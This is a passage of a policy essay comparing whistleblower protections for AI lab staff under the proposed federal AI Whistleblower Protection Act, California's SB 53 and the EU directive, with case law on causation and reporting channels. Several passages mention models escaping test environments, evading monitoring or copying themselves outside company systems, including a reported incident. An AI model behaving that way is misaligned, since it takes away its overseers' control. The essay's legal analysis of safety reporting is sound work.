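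The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) considers the danger clause the bill's most important feature because it fills a gap in existing law. Gitau and colleagues also want the bill to pass, but they would delete the words about the company's response. As they read the bill, a whistleblower would have to show both that the danger existed and that the employer had dealt with it badly. The bill doesn't define an appropriate response, so courts would need years to settle what counts as one. Until then, an employer could point to any response, however cosmetic, and argue that the employee had no protection.

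The sponsors seem to have chosen the wording deliberately, despite the suggestion that it may have been a harmless drafting choice. Their announcement, *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Office of Sen. Chris Coons, 2025), also describes the bill as protecting disclosures of failures to respond to substantial dangers.

Gitau and colleagues say that no comparable federal statute imposes this double burden. New York state law did for 38 years, though its second element was different. Grassley's version would be milder than New York's old rule because a reasonable belief is enough for both parts, but a second condition still deters some people from reporting. In the worked example, 700 of a thousand engineers reported under a broad law with even odds of winning. If they had also seen only a 70 per cent chance of showing that the response was inadequate, the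 number would have fallen to 640.

The extra words give the least protection to the first person to speak up. If an engineer finds that a test environment leaks and tells her manager that afternoon, the company hasn't yet failed to respond, because nobody had told it before. The bill protects reports of conduct that the employee reasonably believes "constitutes" a violation. The Fourth Circuit relied on the same verb when it ruled against Livingston. If a court read the bill as strictly, the engineer's first report would be unprotected, and only a second one, made after her manager ignored the first, would count.

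She could argue that running powerful models in a leaky environment is a poor response to a known kind of risk, whether or not anyone has complained about this instance of it. Her complaint would also go first to the Department of Labor, whose Review Board has accepted warnings of likely future violations since *Sylvester*. But a lawyer advising an engineer beforehand would say the point is arguable, and the bill is supposed to remove that kind of doubt.

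The bill also lacks some of the protections that Congress added to the Whistleblower Protection Act in 2012. It expressly protects reports to a supervisor, which rules out one of the Federal Circuit's exceptions. But it doesn't expressly protect reports made in the course of normal duties, which New York's amended law covers, or reports of information that others already know. A court could therefore bring back something like the *Willis* rule, which would hurt safety researchers most.

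The federal bill doesn't cover reports about breaches of state law, so an engineer who reported that her company was violating its framework under SB 53 would be protected only if the breach also left a danger unaddressed. Researchers at independent evaluation organisations often test a lab's models before release, but they don't work for the lab, and many have no paid contract with it. Gitau and colleagues conclude that the bill wouldn't protect them against the lab.

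### Where the bills stand in December 2026

None of these proposals is law. Grassley's bill was still with the Senate Committee on Health, Education, Labor and Pensions in July 2026, according to PolicySoup's tracking page, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*.

In June 2026 Grassley and Coons filed a nearly identical version of the original bill as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Sayidali and colleagues call this the proposal's best chance of a vote. They also say the amendment added contractors, but the original bill already covered them. Senators file far more amendments to the defence bill than the Senate debates. The Congressional Record (2026) for 23 June lists many of them with the order "to lie on the table", which means that a senator can call them up later. There is no sign that the Senate has called up this one.

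The Great American AI Act, a wider House bill, combines whistleblower provisions with safety frameworks and independent verification, according to *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*, a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. In June it was a discussion draft that had not been formally introduced. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that the draft could override several state laws, including the three states' frontier AI laws. Staff in California might then gain a federal danger clause but lose the state duties that make the violation track useful.

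Part of that draft became the FRONTIER Act. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the bill on 23 July, as the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte announced in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). According to the essay *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, it contains the draft's core on oversight of frontier developers but none of its whistleblower section. Obernolte isn't hostile to whistleblower protections, since he also introduced the House version of Grassley's bill.

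Trahan has since revised the FRONTIER Act, and two competing proposals have followed. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released draft text of the SAFE AI Act on 2 December, and Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act the next day. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three. All would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. MONITOR would require a licence before release, SAFE AI would place government evaluators inside the companies, and FRONTIER is the least prescriptive.

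Neither their comparison nor the announcement from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), mentions whistleblowers. The announcement highlights safety frameworks, incident reporting, penalties and emergency powers. The full texts of SAFE AI, MONITOR and the revised FRONTIER Act may still contain whistleblower protections, but their sponsors clearly chose to emphasize other provisions.

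Campaigners have also given whistleblower protections lower priority. In September, a coalition that included Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute wrote to Senate leaders with its minimum demands for a federal law. The letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), listed whistleblower protections separately, among other measures that "deserve Congress's attention".

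The omission matters more because the new duties are specific. Kelley (2026), in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, reports that Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted the bill to address containment after the Hugging Face incident. If federal law required secure test environments, an engineer who warned about an insecure one would be reporting a violation, but would have no new federal remedy unless the same bill or Grassley's supplied one. SAFE AI's government evaluators would presumably be civil servants, so the Whistleblower Protection Act would protect an evaluator who warned of a substantial and specific danger, but not a company engineer who gave the same warning.

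The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Any bill it hasn't passed by then lapses, and sponsors would have to introduce it again.

### Whether the wording protects early warnings

The table gives a reading of how five warnings would fare. The first three assume that the company is breaking no law.

| Warning | New York before 2022 | New York now | Grassley's bill | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
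| A near-certain accident that would kill or seriously injure 45 people | No | Yes | Yes, if the company hasn't responded properly | No |
| A 2 per cent chance of an accident that would kill 5,000 | No | Doubtful | Doubtful | Arguable |
| A leaky test environment, with no sign yet of who might get hurt | No | Doubtful | Doubtful | Doubtful |
| Weak security around a model's weights | No | Only if it endangers the public | Yes | Often, at a large developer |
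| Managers skip a test that the published framework promised | No | Yes | Only if it leaves a danger unaddressed | Yes, at a large developer |

The first two rows show that the two laws favour different warnings, so the federal wording isn't simply a looser version of SB 53. The small chance of 5,000 deaths makes the better claim under SB 53, but under *Chambers* the near-certain accident qualifies easily, while a court might well call a 2 per cent risk speculative. The federal statute requires a danger to be both substantial and specific. Likelihood and timing decide whether it is specific, so a judge can't let the size of a disaster make up for its low probability.

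Catastrophic AI risks tend to be weak on those two factors. An engineer who thinks a future model might escape its developers' control usually can't name the date, the mechanism or the victims. SB 53's drafters had this kind of risk most in mind, but warnings about it may get less protection under the supposedly broader wording.

"Public health or safety" also doesn't obviously cover financial losses, whereas SB 53's threshold does. New York's courts have refused to treat billing fraud as a danger to health or safety, and a court might say the same of an AI-run attack that emptied bank accounts or, as at Hugging Face, reached customers' data. Grassley's bill adds "national security", which would cover some such attacks but probably not all. Sayidali and colleagues call the federal approach considerably broader than California's. That is true for physical dangers of moderate size, which are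 probably the ones staff see most often, but not for every kind of danger.

Courts ask for a concrete basis, and each incident supplies one, so in this respect the employee's position improves over time. In June 2026, an engineer's warning that a model could break out of its test environment and attack another company might have resembled the prison psychologist's. After July, she would have had accidents to cite, and her warning would have been more like Chambers's. The wording therefore gives more protection to someone who warns that a known kind of failure will happen again than to the first person to foresee it.

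"Decades of use" is a weaker reason to adopt the phrase than it sounds. For much of that time, the Federal Circuit's exceptions kept civil servants from relying on the law, and only a small share of the wrongdoing they see involves danger to the public. Gitau and colleagues count three decades of case law as an advantage of the phrase, but they also call the standard "demanding enough on its own". A settled meaning makes it easier for lawyers to advise clients, though they will sometimes have to tell a client that she isn't covered.

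There is no direct evidence that the wording brings in warnings earlier. The closest evidence is the Merit Systems Protection Board's 2010 survey, in which many civil servants already covered by this clause doubted that a problem would be serious enough to report. The *Chambers* factors do little to settle that doubt, since an employee must still judge how likely, how soon and how severe the harm would be. But she doesn't have to forecast casualties, and a rough judgement about likelihood is closer to a safety engineer's ordinary work.

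The fourth row of the table, which comes from the least discussed part of Grassley's bill, may be a better model for early warnings. An employee reporting a lapse that exposes AI systems to theft doesn't need to show any danger to the public, only that the lapse could let someone acquire the technology. A similar clause for lapses that could let a model get out of its test environment or evade monitoring would have protected an engineer who foresaw the July incident. She would have had to describe only the weakness, which she understood, and could have left the regulator to assess its consequences.

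## Warnings raised inside the company, to regulators and to the public

An engineer who finds a weak test environment will usually tell her manager long before she considers writing to a regulator. Whom she tells can determine whether the law protects her, because most whistleblower statutes list who may receive a protected disclosure. The table compares five American laws with the European Union's 2019 Whistleblower Directive.

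| Law | Telling a manager | Telling a regulator | Telling the press |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley | Yes | Yes, a federal one | No |
| Dodd-Frank | Only if she has also told the SEC | Yes, the SEC | No |
| Whistleblower Protection Act (civil servants) | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless the information is secret by law |
| New York, since 2022 | Yes | Yes, but usually after trying the employer first | No |
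| SB 53's danger track | Yes | Yes, the Attorney General or a federal authority | No |
| EU directive | Yes | Yes | In an emergency, or after an authority has failed to act |

The Dodd-Frank row is the odd one, and it comes from a Supreme Court decision in 2018.

### Paul Somers and the SEC

Paul Somers, a vice president at Digital Realty Trust from 2010 to 2014, told senior managers about possible breaches of securities law, and the company dismissed him. He hadn't told the SEC, although nothing had prevented him from doing so, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Digital Realty Trust, Inc. v. Somers*. He also missed the 180-day deadline for a Sarbanes-Oxley complaint. Seven months after his dismissal, he sued under Dodd-Frank, which has a much longer deadline.

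Dodd-Frank's definition of a whistleblower excludes Somers because he never reported to the SEC. But one of the act's clauses forbids employers to retaliate against a whistleblower for making disclosures that Sarbanes-Oxley protects. Those disclosures include reports to a manager, so the clause seems to cover him.

The SEC had tried to settle this in 2011 with a rule that required people to report to the SEC to earn a reward but not to get protection. Most courts followed it. In *Somers v. Digital Realty Trust* (2017), the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, ruled for Somers because it thought the rule matched what Congress had intended. The Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, had read the definition literally in 2013.

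The Supreme Court sided with the company by nine votes to none. SCOTUSblog's *Whistling while you work is whistling in the wind* takes the reader through Justice Ginsburg's opinion, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Congress defined "whistleblower" for the whole section, so the definition governs the protection as well as the rewards.
2. Congress knew how to protect a wider group, because it had done so in Sarbanes-Oxley and in another part of Dodd-Frank, on consumer finance.
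3. The purpose of the programme was to get people to tell the SEC, and a remedy reserved for people who do so serves that purpose.
4. The clause on Sarbanes-Oxley disclosures still has some work to do. It helps an employee who tells both the SEC and her manager, and whose employer punishes her for telling the manager.
5. Because the text is clear, the SEC's rule gets no deference.

Three of the justices accepted the argument from the text but not the one from purpose.

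The government had objected that this makes the legality of identical retaliation depend on whether the victim had contacted the SEC. The Court accepted that consequence, and also that lawyers and auditors, whose professional rules can require them to raise a problem internally, get Dodd-Frank's protection only if they report to the SEC before the employer retaliates. A company that fires someone the day after an internal complaint is therefore less likely to be liable under Dodd-Frank than one that waits a month, because the employee has had less time to contact the SEC.

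After the ruling, Sarbanes-Oxley still protected reports like Somers's, but internal reporters lost the longer deadline, the double back pay and the direct route to court. In terms of the worked example, the chance of coverage stayed about the same and the compensation fell. The case is therefore a poor test of what happens when a law narrows the subjects it covers, but a better test of whether people change whom they tell.

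### What insiders did before and after the ruling

The SEC's report for the 2018 financial year said the rise in tips "may have been attributable, in part," to the decision, according to Crowell & Moring's *SEC Whistleblower Office Reports Record Numbers for FY2018*. Yearly tips rose from about 4,500 to about 5,300, then stayed level in 2019. A single step up would be expected from a change in the rules. But the SEC also announced its largest awards up to then in March 2018, and many tips come from investors and other outsiders who have no employer to fear.

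The SEC used to publish the share of insiders receiving whistleblower awards who had first raised the problem inside the company. *Going Dark(er)* (Platt, 2023) collects the figures. The share was about 83 per cent for all awards up to 2017 and up to 2018, and about 85 per cent up to 2019. It was 81 per cent among people who received awards in 2020 alone, and more than 75 per cent in 2021 alone. In most years the SEC also counted insiders who hadn't spoken up but understood that their supervisor or compliance staff already knew, so the share who had reported the problem themselves was somewhat lower.

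The slight fall after 2019 isn't evidence that *Digital Realty* discouraged people from reporting to their managers. Awards usually follow tips by several years, so most of these recipients had probably decided whether to do so before February 2018. Later figures might have shown an effect, but the SEC dropped the statistic from its 2022 report without explanation, as Platt noticed. It is also missing from the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2024* (2024) and *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026).

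The older figures do support the idea that warnings start with a manager. Roughly four in five insiders who won SEC awards went to their own company first, although no rule required it and they could have gone straight to the SEC for a share of the penalty. (The SEC may raise an award for someone who used internal channels, which mildly encourages this.) The figures leave out problems that a manager fixed, because those never become SEC cases. In one case in the 2024 report, a whistleblower's persistent internal complaints led the employer to investigate and report itself to the SEC.

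A researcher could still measure the ruling's effect with company data. The Fifth Circuit had excluded purely internal reporters since 2013, so the Supreme Court changed little in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, but it took away a protection that employees in New York and California had. If the decision discouraged internal reports, those about accounting should have fallen in New York and California after February 2018, relative to Texas.

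### Two million hotline reports

Data on internal reporting exist because Sarbanes-Oxley made listed companies set up channels for complaints about accounting, and many pay a contractor to run a hotline and a web form. *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) uses records from the largest such contractor, NAVEX Global, covering nearly two million reports at more than 1,000 listed American firms. The data included the category of each report, how much detail it contained and how often managers opened it, but not its text or anyone's name.

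One study found that firms with more internal reports later had fewer and smaller government fines and material lawsuits. If more reports mainly meant more wrongdoing, fines and lawsuits should have increased. The result fits better with the explanation that reports alert managers to problems while they are still cheap to fix.

*Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (2018), the two researchers' CLS Blue Sky Blog summary of an earlier version of the study, gives the size of the association in about 900 firms. A firm one standard deviation above average in its use of the system had 3.9 per cent fewer pending lawsuits the following year and paid 8.9 per cent less in settlements. Over three years, the differences were 6.9 and 20.4 per cent. Heavier use of the internal system was not associated with more reports to regulators.

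These are correlations, and good management could explain some of them. The firms that used their reporting systems most were older and more profitable, and in a subsample, firms with weak governance used them less. A company that encourages staff to speak up probably does other things that keep it out of court. But firms with more problems ought to have both more reports and more lawsuits, which could hide some of the benefit of reporting.

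Congress required companies to set up the reporting channels for accounting complaints, but only 0.7 per cent of the reports were about accounting. More than half concerned harassment, discrimination and other personnel matters, 15.7 per cent concerned business integrity, and 8.1 per cent concerned workplace safety. Nearly all the reports associated with fewer lawsuits were therefore on subjects that the companies had chosen to accept. If the companies had accepted only the complaints covered by the statute, they would have received almost none of these reports.

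Stubben and Welch also found that accounting reports made up a smaller share of the total after 2010, when Dodd-Frank introduced financial rewards for reporting to the SEC. Some employees may have taken accounting complaints outside the company, but growth in other kinds of reports would also lower the share.

### The internal channel under SB 53

SB 53 requires every large frontier developer to run an anonymous internal channel for covered employees. They may use it to report information that they believe in good faith indicates a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act's transparency duties. The company must update the reporting employee every month on its investigation and any action taken. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom a report accuses.

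The monthly updates address the reason civil servants gave most often for staying silent, the belief that nobody would act. The quarterly updates make it harder for a board to claim later that it didn't know. On paper, this channel is better than what Sarbanes-Oxley requires.

The act's weak point, as LawAI noticed, is that it applies two different tests. An employee can use the channel in good faith, meaning that she honestly believes what she reports, but to have a claim if the company punishes her, she needs reasonable cause for the belief. Suppose an engineer sees two odd log entries and becomes convinced that a model is preparing to copy itself outside the company's systems. She is entitled to report it. But if the company identifies and dismisses her, and a court decides that nobody with her training could have drawn that conclusion from two log entries, the act's own retaliation clause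 won't help her.

The company may be able to identify an anonymous whistleblower without much difficulty. The act doesn't expressly forbid the company to try, and the fewer people who can use the reporting channel, the shorter the list of suspects. If five people run a particular test, an anonymous report describing its results does little to hide who wrote it.

Reasonable cause is not a demanding standard, so the gap exposes only people with quite thin evidence. But a channel like this exists partly to collect thin evidence, because several weak reports together might amount to solid evidence. The catastrophic threshold is the bigger limit because it applies to the channel as well as to the protection. An engineer who finds a worrying risk that falls short of catastrophic has no statutory right to use the channel unless she can point to a breach of the act. Labs are free to open their channels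 to any concern, as the firms in the hotline study did.

A narrow threshold for protection probably discourages few people from raising a concern for the first time. Someone who casually tells her manager that the test environment looks badly configured isn't thinking about the Labor Code. The law starts to matter when the manager dismisses the concern and she has to decide whether to raise it again. Her first remark may then count against her, because it didn't report a catastrophic danger and the company can say it never received a warning the law covers.

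An employee who reports outside the company has to choose the right office. She can take a warning of catastrophic danger to the Attorney General or a "federal authority", but the act doesn't define the second term, and LawAI thinks it may not include members of Congress. She can go to the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the companies' incident reports, only with a violation of law. The act doesn't require either state office to keep her name confidential or accept anonymous reports.

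### When reporting is the job

Most whistleblowers step outside their ordinary work to report something, but a safety researcher who writes that a model failed a test is doing her job. Lawyers call this kind of report duty speech, and an employer can argue that it isn't whistleblowing.

The best-known case supporting the argument is *Garcetti v. Ceballos* (2006). Richard Ceballos, a deputy district attorney in Los Angeles, wrote a memo telling his superiors that a sworn statement used to get a search warrant contained serious misrepresentations. He said the office then reassigned him and refused him a promotion. The Supreme Court ruled against him 5–4. It held that public employees who speak as part of their official duties aren't speaking as citizens, so the First Amendment doesn't protect them from discipline for that speech.

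*Garcetti* doesn't bind a private AI lab, because the First Amendment restrains only the government. It matters here because judges have applied similar reasoning to statutes, as the Federal Circuit did in its *Willis* rule for civil servants. Some lawmakers and tribunals have rejected that reasoning. The Labor Department's Review Board held in 2010 that Sarbanes-Oxley covers reports employees make as part of their duties. New York's amended law and California's section 1102.5 also cover such reports. Ganz and Koch (2026), in *AI Whistleblowing Law*, point out that protection still varies from state to state, and they want any AI statute to cover these reports without requiring extra proof.

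An employee who reports a violation can rely on section 1102.5, which protects reports made as part of the job. SB 53's clause protecting warnings of catastrophic danger doesn't mention job duties, so a lab could argue that it excludes warnings employees make as part of their job. That argument should fail, because the clause protects only people responsible for handling the risk of critical safety incidents, and it would protect almost nobody if their ordinary work didn't count.

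It is reasonable for employers to worry that if every memo from a safety team is a protected disclosure, everyone on the team will have made dozens of them, and any dismissal can be presented as retaliation. But the employee still has to connect a particular report to the dismissal. Excluding the whole team from protection would be a crude fix, because its members are likely to see a problem first.

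### The three tiers in the EU directive

The European directive is built around reporting channels, arranged in tiers. The first tier requires organisations with at least 50 workers to run an internal channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. The second is a public authority, which must also acknowledge and follow up reports. Employees may go directly to the authority, although the directive encourages them to try the company first where that would work. Ganz and Koch value the deadlines because they think people are deterred most by expecting that nothing will be done. California's Attorney General has no such deadline.

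The third tier is disclosure to the public, including the press. The directive protects a person who has already reported to an authority, whether or not she tried the company first, if nobody has taken appropriate action in time. It also protects her if she has reasonable grounds to believe that the public interest faces an imminent or manifest danger, such as a risk of irreversible damage, or that going to the authority would be useless or would expose her to retaliation. The "Right to Warn" signatories asked American companies for something similar.

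The directive also covers more types of reporter than SB 53, including contractors, job applicants and former staff. It protects reasonable suspicions about breaches that are "very likely to occur", so Mark Livingston's warning about the vaccine plant would have had a much better chance of protection.

The EU Whistleblower Directive protects reports of breaches of EU law in listed fields, but it has no general clause protecting reports of danger. AI rules were not on the list until 2 August 2026, when an amendment in the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, took effect. Employees can now claim the directive's protection when they report that a developer has broken the act, for instance by failing to assess or reduce the systemic risks of a powerful model.

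The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models, opened a reporting tool in November 2025. People can use it anonymously and exchange messages with officials afterwards. Ganz and Koch, who both advised on the project, describe it as the first whistleblowing channel specialised in AI. For roughly the first eight months, staff could use it to report a breach of the AI Act, but the directive did not yet protect such reports.

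How much this helps at the labs with the strongest models is uncertain. The directive works through the national laws of EU member states, so an engineer in Dublin or Paris is far better protected than a colleague in San Francisco, who can use the tool but may have no European court to turn to if dismissed. The AI Act also largely exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market. A warning about an unreleased model may therefore not concern a breach, and the emergency tier would then be unavailable too, even if the employee fears irreversible damage.

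### Talking to reporters

American employees who go to the press usually do so without protection. *Tides v. Boeing* (2011) concerned two auditors whom Boeing dismissed after they told a Seattle newspaper about what they saw as weak controls over the company's financial systems. They argued that a newspaper story can bring information to regulators and Congress. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, held that Sarbanes-Oxley protects only disclosures to the recipients it lists, which do not include journalists.

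Ganz and Koch call protection for public disclosure "unprecedented in the US" and advise against including it in AI bills for that reason. They are close to right about private companies, but civil servants are an exception. Teresa Chambers and Robert MacLean both eventually won their cases after talking to reporters about risks to public safety, which is roughly the subject that matters for AI. Congress has never extended that protection to private employers generally.

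There are fair reasons for caution about protecting warnings to the public. A journalist can't order a company to fix anything, and a public account of how a model gets past its safeguards could help someone misuse it. The EU partly addresses these concerns by making the press a last resort except in emergencies. The case for protecting public warnings is stronger where the official recipient of a report has little power to act, as in California when a danger breaks no law.

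Some insiders at AI companies talk to reporters even without legal protection. On 24 November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. This warning about public danger reached the public while the models were still unreleased. A source who trusts a reporter to keep her name out of the story may feel little need for a statute.

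If her company identified her, SB 53 would give her no claim for speaking to Axios, and the federal immunity for trade secrets wouldn't cover the conversation either. She might still have a case if she had earlier given the same warning to her manager or the Attorney General, with reasonable cause to believe the danger was catastrophic, and could show that this earlier report contributed to her dismissal. The company would argue that it fired her for the leak.

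## Who has to prove what in a retaliation claim

Employers rarely admit that they dismissed someone for making a report. They cite a leak, a reorganisation or a poor review, and often that reason is at least partly true. The law therefore needs rules for how large a part the report must have played in the dismissal and which side loses when the evidence is unclear.

A hypothetical case shows how much the choice of rule matters. An engineer at a large AI developer tells her manager that a test environment leaks, although the company's published framework promises to isolate it. Six weeks later the company lays off a tenth of her department, and her manager includes her. Her last review, written three months before the warning, was mediocre. Between the warning and the layoffs, the manager complains in an email that she has held up a release.

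Her report concerns a broken framework promise, so the law protects it and only the reason for her dismissal is in dispute. Suppose the jurors think it 80 per cent likely that the report played some part in the manager's decision to dismiss her, 65 per cent likely that it was one of the main reasons, and 40 per cent likely that she would have kept her job without it. That leaves a 60 per cent chance that the company would have dismissed her anyway.

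### Three tests of causation

The hardest test for an employee is decisive cause, which lawyers call but-for causation. She must prove on the balance of probabilities (more likely than not) that she would have kept her job if she had never made the report. The jurors put the engineer's chance of being right at 40 per cent, so she loses under this test. Moberly gives retaliation claims under Title VII, the main federal law against discrimination at work, as an example of where it applies.

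Under an easier test, she has to prove that the report was a motivating factor, meaning one of the employer's real reasons. The probability of that is 65 per cent, so she passes. But under the version that the Supreme Court adopted in 1977 for public employees' free-speech claims, the employer still wins if it proves, also on the balance of probabilities, that it would have done the same thing without the speech. The probability of this "same-action defence" being true is 60 per cent, so she loses again.

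The easiest test for an employee to meet requires only that the report was a contributing factor, meaning that it played some part in the employer's decision, alongside any other reasons. Under Sarbanes-Oxley and many later laws, the employee must prove this on the balance of probabilities. The employer must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report. Courts attach no percentage to that standard, though lawyers sometimes think of it as around 75 per cent. The company's 60 per cent isn't enough, so the engineer wins.

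The company's heavier burden of proof produced that result, not her easier first step, since she had also passed the motivating-factor test. The table varies the one figure that decides the case and assumes that she clears the first step each time.

| Chance the company would have dismissed her anyway | Decisive cause | Motivating factor, ordinary same-action defence | Contributing factor, clear and convincing defence |
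|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Wins | Wins | Wins |
| 60% | Loses | Loses | Wins |
| 90% | Loses | Loses | Loses |

The two-step scheme therefore changes the outcome for employees whose company probably would have acted anyway but can't prove it convincingly. The easier first step matters when the employee's evidence is weaker. Without the manager's email, the jurors might think it 55 per cent likely that the report played some part but only 45 per cent likely that it was a main reason. She would then get past the first step only under the contributing-factor test.

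A mediocre review shows that the company could have dismissed her, but the defence requires proof that it would have, so the review doesn't settle where she falls in the table. Under the Supreme Court's opinion, reproduced in Justia's *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2024), the question is what the employer would have done to an otherwise identical employee who had made no report. If five colleagues with the same review kept their jobs, the 60 per cent figure should fall. If the company drew up its list in May and she gave her warning in June, the figure should rise close to certainty.

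### Murray v. UBS

Trevor Murray wrote research on commercial mortgage bonds for the bank UBS, and SEC rules required him to certify that the views in it were his own. In December 2011 and January 2012 he told a supervisor that two traders were pressing him to slant his reports in their favour. UBS fired him about a month after the second complaint, despite a recent strong review. UBS said it was cutting costs and had eliminated thousands of jobs. A jury applied the two-step scheme and awarded Murray $903,300.

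The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, set the verdict aside in 2022 because the trial judge hadn't told the jury that Murray must prove retaliatory intent. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision in February 2024. It held that an employee must show that the report contributed to the employer's action, but not that the employer bore any ill will. Because motive is hard for an employee to prove, Congress made the employer prove, at the second step, that it would have taken the same action without the report. UBS had warned that employers would be liable for innocent decisions. The Court answered that this same-action defence protects them, and that Congress had deliberately given them less protection than a motivating-factor rule would.

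It is enough for the engineer to show that her manager chose her because her warnings slowed down releases, even if he liked and respected her.

In *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2025), two of three Second Circuit judges threw out Murray's verdict again, this time because the trial judge had defined a contributing factor as something that "tended to affect in any way" the decision to dismiss him. The majority objected to "tended to" because it let jurors ask whether whistleblowing is the sort of thing that gets people fired, rather than whether it got Murray fired. The majority also objected to "affect in any way", because a report can affect a dismissal without helping to cause it. Its example is a company that consults its lawyers about the risk of a lawsuit before dismissing a whistleblower, which changes how the dismissal happens even if the report was no part of the reason for it.

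Murray's lawyers argued in the *Murray v UBS Securities Petition* (2025) that eight other federal appeals courts had adopted the definition that the Second Circuit rejected. In November 2025, the Supreme Court declined to hear the case (Claims Journal, *Supreme Court Declines Bid to Revive UBS Whistleblower’s Jury Award*, 2025). The trial judge ordered a retrial in February 2026, then dismissed the case in March after the two sides reached a settlement in principle (Jarvis, *UBS Whistleblower Suit Ends In Settlement After Retrial Order*, 2026). Murray first sued in 2012 (Bloomberg Law, *UBS Settles With Ex-Strategist Who Claimed to Be Whistleblower*, 2026).

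UBS called the dispute over the definition "pure semantics". The *Murray Cert Reply* (2025) answered that an appeals court would hardly throw out a verdict over semantics. The difference probably matters a good deal to someone who can show only that the dismissal came soon after the report, but little to someone with an email like the engineer's. Civil servants have an easier time because, under the Whistleblower Protection Act, they can establish a contributing factor just by showing that the official knew of the disclosure and acted within a reasonable time afterwards. Six weeks would almost certainly qualify.

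### Lawson v. PPG and California's rule

California adopted the two-step scheme in 2003, in section 1102.6 of its Labor Code, for claims under the general whistleblower statute. A legislative committee hoped it would "encourage earlier and more frequent reporting of wrongdoing", which critics of SB 53 also want. But many courts kept using an older method for another 19 years.

Under that method, named after the 1973 case *McDonnell Douglas v. Green*, the employee establishes a basic case, the employer offers a legitimate reason, and the employee must then prove that the reason is a pretext. The method suits cases where the employer had only one true reason. When the employer had both a legitimate reason and a retaliatory one, the employee tends to lose because the legitimate reason is genuine.

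Wallen Lawson (no connection to the *Lawson* case about contractors) sold paint for PPG in Southern California. He said his supervisor told him to tint slow-selling paint to colours nobody had ordered, so that the retailer would have to sell it at a deep discount and PPG wouldn't have to buy it back. Lawson complained twice to the company's ethics hotline. PPG investigated and eventually stopped the practice, but the supervisor stayed in charge of Lawson's evaluations. Lawson was already missing sales targets and on a performance improvement plan, and PPG fired him some months later. A federal judge ruled against him without a trial because he couldn't show that PPG's complaints about his performance were a pretext.

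In *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes, Inc.* (Kruger, 2022), California's highest court unanimously held that section 1102.6 replaces the older method entirely. An employee can win even if the employer's stated reason was genuine, provided that retaliation also contributed. The same rule governs whether a case goes to trial. PPG objected that this would let weak claims reach trial, and Justice Kruger answered that an employer with convincing proof of the same-action defence can still end a case early.

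The decision matters to the hypothetical engineer because her review was mediocre and the layoffs did happen. Under the older method, a judge might well have dismissed her claim on those grounds before any juror saw the manager's email.

Kruger also wrote that section 1102.6 requires proof of retaliatory intent. This may conflict less than it seems to with what the Supreme Court said about Sarbanes-Oxley two years later, because under Kruger's opinion one retaliatory reason is enough and the employer need not have been hostile. Kruger also quoted with approval the "tends to affect in any way" definition that the Second Circuit has since rejected, so on that point an engineer in San Francisco probably has an easier first step than a Sarbanes-Oxley claimant in New York.

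Employers can still win at the second step. Donald Ververka sued California's veterans department, and a jury found that his protected disclosures had contributed to his dismissal. He got nothing, because the jury also found that the department would have dismissed him anyway for legitimate reasons. The appeal court treated this as a complete defence (Oncidi (2024), *Ververka v. Department of Veterans Affairs*). In November 2025, the Federal Circuit ruled on the same ground against a laboratory scientist whom a military hospital had removed during her probationary period (Counsel Stack's *Howard v. Department of Defense* (2025)).

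### SB 53 and the 90-day presumption

SB 53's burden of proof, in the text FindLaw published, copies section 1102.6 almost word for word, so courts will probably follow *Lawson* and *Ververka* in SB 53 cases. To get a court order under the act while the case is pending, an employee needs to show only reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the law, a lower standard than the balance of probabilities. With the manager's email and the six-week gap, the engineer would have a good chance of getting one. The order couldn't stop the company from disciplining her for something unrelated.

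Since January 2024, California law has also presumed that an employee's retaliation claim is valid if her employer punished her within 90 days of certain protected activity, and the employer has to rebut that presumption. The rule is in section 98.6 of the Labor Code, and it may help someone who relies on SB 53, depending on how a court reads that section's list of protected activities.

Section 98.6 refers to the chapter of the Labor Code that begins at section 1101 (Justia, *2024 California Code*, 2024). That chapter includes section 1102.5, so the presumption should cover an ordinary report of a violation, and National Law Review's *New California Law Makes It Easier for Employees to Establish Retaliation Claims* (2023) concludes the same. But the legislature put SB 53's whistleblower provisions in a new chapter, 5.1 (Counsel Stack, *California § 1107*, 2025), which section 98.6 doesn't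 mention.

An SB 53 claimant could rely on a catch-all in section 98.6 that protects the exercise of "any rights afforded them". The California Department of Industrial Relations' *Laws that Prohibit Retaliation and Discrimination* describes these as rights under the Labor Code, which contains SB 53's whistleblower rights. But the presumption had been in force for more than a year when the legislature wrote SB 53, and the legislature didn't extend it to the new chapter. The department's list of retaliation laws that the Labor Commissioner enforces also has no entry for SB 53 between sections 1102.5 and 1137. The presumption probably covers the violation track, but its reach over the danger track is uncertain.

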